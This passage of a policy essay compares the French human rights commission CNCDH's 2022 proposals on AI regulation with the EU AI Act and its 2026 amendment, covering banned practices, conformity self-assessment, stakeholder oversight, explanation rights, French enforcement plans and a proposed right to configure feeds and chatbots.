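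The final Act treats AI that helps judges research or apply the law as high-risk. It also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Whether the ban covers American-style reoffending scores is debatable, since they may also draw on past convictions.

### How to choose what to ban

The CNCDH complained that the European Commission had not explained how it chose the practices to ban. It proposed applying the proportionality test to this choice too. For example, emotion recognition in hiring would fail the first step, because a method that cannot read emotions reliably is unsuitable for choosing staff.

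The test is harder to use for bans than the CNCDH suggested, because courts normally apply it to a particular interference with a right. Using the same software may pass the test in a search for a kidnapped child but fail it in a search for a car thief, which is why the biometric ban needs exceptions. The CNCDH did not work through the test for each of its red lines, and said it had not examined every application in detail.

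Its complaint was still fair. Four years later, the European Commission acknowledged that the Act has criteria for the high-risk list but none for the bans, so the Commission had to infer some. It now looks for new practices that violate EU values or fundamental rights, are not yet banned, and are not adequately addressed by other EU laws. These criteria are clearer than in 2021, but they do not include whether a milder rule would be enough.

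The review used these criteria to assess suggestions from member states and the public. Most member states that took part saw no need to change the list, mainly because they had little experience with it. Of 547 responses to the public consultation, just over 10% proposed new bans. The European Commission counted everyone who did not comment on the question as satisfied with the list, so the apparent support for it means little.

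### Bans the CNCDH did not propose in 2022

The 2024 text also bans two practices that were not among the CNCDH's red lines. The first ban covers the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage to build facial recognition databases. The second covers systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.

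The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, added two bans that have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers realistic sexual images, videos or audio of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers pointed to the spread of "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and described such material as sexual violence, especially against women.

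A provider breaks these bans if it sells a system made to produce the banned material. It also breaks them if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A general image generator with effective filters therefore remains legal, even if someone occasionally gets around the filters. A deployer breaks the bans only if it uses a system in order to produce the material.

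Under recital 13 of the AI Act, people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. If a teenager makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, the new ban applies to the company behind an unsafe app, and the teenager's conduct is a matter for national criminal law.

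## What should protect people once a system, or a chatbot, is in use?

Most uses of AI fall outside the bans. For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider itself carries out the conformity assessment.

### How a provider checks its own system

The Act's requirements are general. A high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, for instance, but the Act does not say how to measure this. The European Commission has therefore asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to work out the details in harmonised standards. Experts from national bodies such as France's AFNOR, many of whom work in industry, draft these standards. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A provider may use another method but must then show that its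 system complies.

Under Article 43, the company that sells the CV-sorting tool would check its own quality management system and compare its technical documentation with the requirements. It would also check that the tool's design and monitoring plan match the documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the tool in the EU database. No outsider would have to examine the tool before its sale. The provider of a biometric system, however, needs an assessment by an approved outside body unless it has followed harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them.

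The obvious alternative to a declaration by the provider is prior authorisation, as for medicines. According to CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), an opinion from the French pilot committee on digital ethics, neither the Parliament nor the Council challenged the choice of a declaration.

The CNCDH called the draft's provider-led monitoring necessary but insufficient for systems that put fundamental rights at significant risk. It said approved outside bodies "or even" the provider would control this monitoring, although self-assessment was already the rule in seven of the eight high-risk areas. It did not discuss harmonised standards, which is a gap because much of the Act's practical content depends on them. A standard can specify how the company should compare the tool's error rates for men and women, but how large a difference is acceptable is a question of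 discrimination law, which engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to answer.

The CNCDH was open to certification and labels, provided that a regulator supervised them and they accompanied binding rules. It considered companies' ethics guides insufficient because they depend on the industry's goodwill.

Forestier, Broadbent and colleagues (2021) raised a different concern about compliance in *D’une économie de l’attention à une culture de l’attention*, a provisional white paper from the French think tank #Leplusimportant. They thought the draft AI Act and two draft laws on online platforms were right to regulate in advance, but warned that the framework could cause more problems than it solves if compliance makes it harder to enter the market. The title page names Florian Forestier as the author, "with" Stefana Broadbent, Mehdi Khamassi and Zolynski, so Zolynski may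 not have written this passage.

### Oversight by the people affected

The CNCDH wanted deployers to keep checking a system for as long as they use it, partly because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Like the benefit office's system, a hiring tool may copy old prejudices from its training data. It may also use harmless-looking data, such as someone's diet, as a stand-in for a protected trait, such as their religion.

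Suppose the supermarket chain receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and the tool recommends 300 of the men and 200 of the women for interview. A rejected woman learns only that the chain turned her down. She can't see the gap without the totals, which the chain holds. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups may differ in relevant experience, but it is a good reason to investigate.

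If the prior impact assessment found a significant risk, the CNCDH wanted the deployer, stakeholders and affected people to carry out regular tests and surveys. The draft Act already required human oversight of high-risk systems, and the CNCDH wanted a group that included stakeholders to provide it. In a workplace, the group would include staff representatives, who already help assess psychosocial risks through the social and economic committee, the elected staff body in French companies. If the assessment found no significant risk, the deployer could monitor the system alone. The CNCDH also recommended public investment in training for employees and the general public, because they would struggle to oversee a system they didn't understand.

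The final Act gives stakeholders a smaller role. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and report serious incidents. Employers must also inform staff representatives before using such a system at work, but they don't have to involve them in the monitoring. French labour law goes further by requiring companies with at least 50 employees to consult the staff committee before introducing new technology. But the CV-sorting tool affects job applicants most, and they have no seat on that committee. The CNCDH did not say what should happen if its oversight group found a problem and the deployer disagreed.

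### Notice, explanation and human review

The CNCDH thought that people should always know when they are dealing with an AI system, and when a decision about them rests wholly or partly on an algorithm. French public bodies already have to disclose algorithmic decisions, but with many exceptions, including one for preventing and investigating offences. The housing benefit office might rely on this exception to avoid disclosing its fraud scores. The CNCDH accepted that public bodies may sometimes keep an algorithm's rules secret. But it saw no good reason to hide that they used one, since a claimant may need to know this to challenge the decision in court.

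Its refusal of any exception goes too far if it means police must alert a suspect during a secret investigation. Telling people at the time they receive a decision would avoid most of this problem.

On request, French public bodies must also explain how far the algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it used and where that data came from, how it weighted the criteria in the person's case, and what operations it carried out. The CNCDH recommended considering a similar duty for private organisations such as banks, insurers and social networks. It argued that intellectual property need not prevent this, because a rejected borrower needs the main criteria in plain language, not the source code. The EU Court of Justice took a similar view of data protection law in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. If a company invokes trade secrets, an authority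 or court must weigh them against the person's right to an explanation.

The CNCDH also wanted people to be able to ask a human to review any decision with significant consequences for them, even if an algorithm had only contributed to it. The GDPR's protection is narrower, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data and allows several exceptions. Under the CNCDH's proposal, reviewers would receive training on the system's limits and sometimes information that the system never had. They could also depart from its recommendation without extra formalities, which matters because busy staff will usually agree with the system if disagreeing means writing a page of reasons and agreeing takes one click.

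This plan is in some tension with the CNCDH's doubt that much the same safeguards would work for overworked judges. Recruiters and benefit officers are probably just as busy, so the same doubt may apply to them.

| Protection | CNCDH's proposal of 2022 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that one is dealing with an AI system | Always | Article 50: for chatbots unless it is obvious, and for emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes, with exceptions for criminal investigations; since August 2026 |
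| Notice of an AI-assisted decision | Always | Article 26: for high-risk uses in Annex III, from December 2027 |
| Explanation | From public bodies; a duty for private ones to be considered | Article 86: from public and private deployers, for most high-risk uses in Annex III |
| Human review | For decisions with significant consequences | No individual right |
| Complaint to an authority | No specific recommendation | Article 85: for anyone who suspects a breach, since August 2026 |
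| Access to documents for rights bodies | No specific recommendation | Article 77: for high-risk systems |

Article 86 is broader than the CNCDH's formal recommendation in one way, because it covers private companies. A rejected applicant could ask the supermarket chain to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. But the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right depends on the system's high-risk status, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

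A complaint under Article 85 can prompt an investigation, but the Act does not entitle the person who complains to a ruling on their own case. Article 77 may be more useful against discrimination. It lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights see the documentation of high-risk systems and, if that is not enough, request technical tests. These bodies could then look for patterns that no single applicant can see.

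### Enforcement in France

In September 2025, the French economy ministry published a plan to divide enforcement among existing authorities. The DGCCRF, the state's consumer protection and competition directorate, would coordinate them. The CNIL would supervise many of the high-risk uses, including biometrics. The media regulator Arcom would share responsibility for deepfakes, and the banking and insurance supervisor would cover credit scoring. Parliament must grant these powers by law, and it is unclear whether it has finished doing so. In the meantime, the CNIL can act under the GDPR and the Defender of Rights can take up complaints of discrimination, as both could before the Act.

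### The right to configure

The CNCDH also wanted to give people some control over the algorithms they use every day. Its proposed right to configure began with social networks, which Zolynski had discussed on the commission's behalf. The CNCDH's *Retranscription de la vidéo sur la lutte contre la haine en ligne* (2022) is the transcript of a July 2021 video in which she presented its proposals against online hate. She called for judges to keep their role, for a new authority to help with relations between users and platforms, and for stronger duties on platforms. She did not mention the right to configure, but the video shows that she was already a member of the CNCDH nine months before its AI opinion. Her presentation also makes it more likely that she played a significant role in the work on online hate.

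The CNCDH's opinion on online hate, adopted the same month, described the right in detail. People would be able to decide who sees each of their posts and who can reply. They could also choose which subjects and accounts appear in their feed, switch to a feed without personalised recommendations, or make a single search without the platform adding it to their profile. The platform would have to tell them what it was hiding and why.

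Letting people choose their own content may lead them to shut out opposing views. The CNCDH took this risk to pluralism seriously but thought it far better for users to shape their feeds than for platforms to do so in their own economic interests. It also acknowledged that users want control but will spend very little time on it, so it proposed a quick setting next to each item and a permanent dashboard for people who want to adjust more.

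The white paper followed in October 2021 and cited the CNCDH's proposal. Forestier and colleagues added that people should be able to choose how personalised their notifications and feeds are, and how much is left to chance discovery. They based their wider set of users' rights partly on an earlier article that Zolynski wrote with M. Leroy and F. Levin.

They also quoted a warning that Zolynski published in 2020 on *Binaire*, a computing blog hosted by *Le Monde*. She said that powers given to consumers can be a pretence that uses their consent to make their data easier to collect. This is one of the few relevant statements that are clearly her own, and it applies well to cookie banners, where people formally have a choice but mostly click "accept".

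The white paper therefore held that the right could work only if it was easy to use. Timing matters, because an app that asks for settings as soon as it opens will annoy people who are impatient to use it. Forestier and colleagues also thought that individuals, who are in a weak position against large platforms, should not bear the whole burden. They proposed collective legal action, and interoperability between platforms so that people could leave one without losing their contacts.

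The idea gained some attention outside the CNCDH. *Votre attention s’il vous plaît*, a report by CNNum, the digital council Zolynski had left in 2017, listed a right to configure content and senders among new rights that could be debated. The Digital Services Act later adopted part of the idea by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation system that does not use profiling.

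It is unclear how far the 2024 book, *Pour une nouvelle culture de l'attention*, develops the right. In Sorbonne Université's *Preserving attention in the digital age*, Khamassi presents the book as a set of solutions for regaining control of our attention. *Controlling our attention in the digital age*, from ISIR, the robotics institute where Khamassi works, supports alternative interfaces such as Wikipedia's and advises people to turn off automatic notifications where possible. Both suggestions fit the white paper, which also combined individual control with changes to the platforms.

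### From social networks to chatbots

In 2022, the CNCDH extended users' right to configure to cover interactions between people and machines, and named chatbots as a growing example. "Users" here means the people who talk to the chatbot, not deployers. The CNCDH did not list the settings a chatbot should offer.

The right to configure could let users of an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, stop it from starting conversations, limit what it remembers about them, or make it less flattering. But a lonely person might choose more flattery, and many people would never change the settings, so the defaults would matter more than the right itself. The CNCDH had already recommended protective defaults for children on social networks, and the same approach would suit companions. The AI Act contains no general right to configure, but it requires companion apps to make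 clear that people are talking to a machine, and its ban on harmful manipulation covers the worst cases.

CNPEN also recommended in 2023 that designers of generative AI let people adjust their systems. Its main example was "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the system chooses words. A lower temperature makes answers more predictable. Adjusting such settings would help people understand and use the tool, but it would give them much less control than the CNCDH had in mind.

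### General-purpose models and AI companions

The CNCDH's 2022 opinion does not deal with general-purpose models. The final Act requires providers of these models to meet copyright and transparency duties, and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of such models must test them for dangerous behaviour, secure them against attacks and report serious incidents.

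CNPEN had recommended a stricter system, in which all generative AI systems and all foundation models on the market would be treated as high-risk. Taken literally, this would have put a tool for writing greeting cards under the same rules as software that sorts job applicants. The committee also wanted developers to study a model's unexpected behaviour before release, possibly with an independent team that tries to provoke harmful answers, and to publish the results. Releasing a model for free under a non-commercial licence would not have counted as placing it on the market, but its developers would still have had transparency and evaluation duties.

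Zolynski had a limited part in this opinion. Its rapporteurs were Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum. She was not in the working group but is listed among seven people who "also contributed". She probably helped with the legal chapter, which covers copyright, one of her specialities. Being named as a contributor is better evidence that she was involved than membership alone, but it does not show that she supported labelling every generative system high-risk.

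She had a larger role in the committee's 2024 opinion on metaverses, or shared virtual worlds. She co-directed the drafting with the computer scientists Pascal Guitton and Serena Villata, according to Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *IA compagnons* (2026), the programme of a conference on AI companions in Paris on 19 January.

Zolynski was due to open that conference with Magali Lafourcade, the CNCDH's secretary-general, and to speak later with Jean Cattan and Karine Favro about regulating AI companions in France and the EU. The programme gives the subject of the talk but not her arguments. No statement has been found in which Zolynski herself discusses harmonised standards or the duties of general-purpose model providers. Her talk may well have touched on those duties, since most AI companions run on large language models.
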